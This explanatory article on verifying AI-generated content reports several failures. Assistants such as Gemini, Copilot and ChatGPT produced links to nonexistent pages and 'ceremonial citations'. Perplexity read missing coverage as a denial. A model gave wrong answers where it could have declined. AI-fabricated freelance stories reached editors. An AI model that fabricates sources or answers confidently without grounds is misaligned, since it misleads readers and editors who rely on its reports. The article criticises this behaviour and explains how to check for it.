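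An assistant can provide links without having checked a claim. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced some plausible links to pages that did not exist. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called other references "ceremonial citations" because they made an answer look well researched but did not support it.

The exact rates are less certain than these examples. The raters worked for broadcasters whose material the assistants use, and those broadcasters want stricter enforcement of the rules for AI companies. The questions also included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have led Gemini to name broadcasters whose material it had not used.

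The assistants were the free versions of mid-2025, so the figures don't describe current models. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the earlier round used paid versions of some assistants.

### When a search finds nothing

In one error, Perplexity mistook a lack of coverage for a denial. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it found no coverage on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. GPB pointed out that a lack of coverage does not show whether an event happened.

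A failed search is stronger evidence against a claim when the search would have been more likely to succeed if the claim were true. Library catalogues list almost every novel by a famous author, whereas a real therapist with a small practice may have no website. The figures below are invented to show the difference.

| | A famous author wrote this novel | This person is a practising therapist |
|---|---|---|
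| Probability before the search | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of finding nothing if the claim is true | 1% | 30% |
| Chance of finding nothing if the claim is false | 99% | 95% |
| Probability after finding nothing | 8% | 74% |

The failed search is almost enough to conclude that the novel doesn't exist, but for the therapist it is only a reason to keep looking, for example by asking for a registration number. A checker that labels both claims "not supported" hides this difference.

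In 2025 Wired and other publications ran stories by a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard. Most of the stories described the experiences of named people whom Press Gazette could not trace online. A search could neither confirm nor refute these stories, because a private person's account of their own life may be true without appearing anywhere on the web.

Wired became suspicious of a story because of an unusual request for payment. It examined the details, concluded that the story was an AI fabrication, and acknowledged that it had not properly fact-checked it. The Mississippi Free Press had a similar experience in 2026. Its opinion editor wrote that an AI-written column "didn't seem out of the ordinary" until the author sent an invoice in a different name. The editor then found that the links in the author's email signature were dead or had never existed, and that the portrait was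 AI-generated.

The best evidence of fabrication often comes from the people named in the article. Nicholas Hune-Brown, a Toronto magazine editor, contacted a doctor whom a freelancer claimed to have interviewed, and the doctor said they had never spoken. Editors have to find the contact details independently, because writers may supply false ones. When The Grind, another Toronto magazine, challenged writers about their sources, some gave fake phone numbers.

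### Checking by hand

Language models still often give an answer when they don't have a correct one. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly and declined to answer the rest. The test covers factual questions, so the figure is not an error rate for published articles. It is still relevant to them, because a writer who asks for 15 summer novels needs a model that lists only five if it can't name any more real ones.

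On 1 October 2026 Google changed its guidance for website owners who publish AI-generated material. Google now calls it critical that a person checks all such material before it goes online, Rijo (2026) reports in *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing*. This includes page titles, the short descriptions that can appear in search results, and the text that describes images. Google said it updated the page to match its presentations at developer events, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines*. It did not announce any change to how it ranks websites.

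Comparing a book title with the rest of the article is not enough to show that the book exists. The headline "Summer reading list for 2025" matched the list below it, so an editor would have had to look up the books to find the invented ones. Checking all 15 titles in a library catalogue might have taken half an hour.
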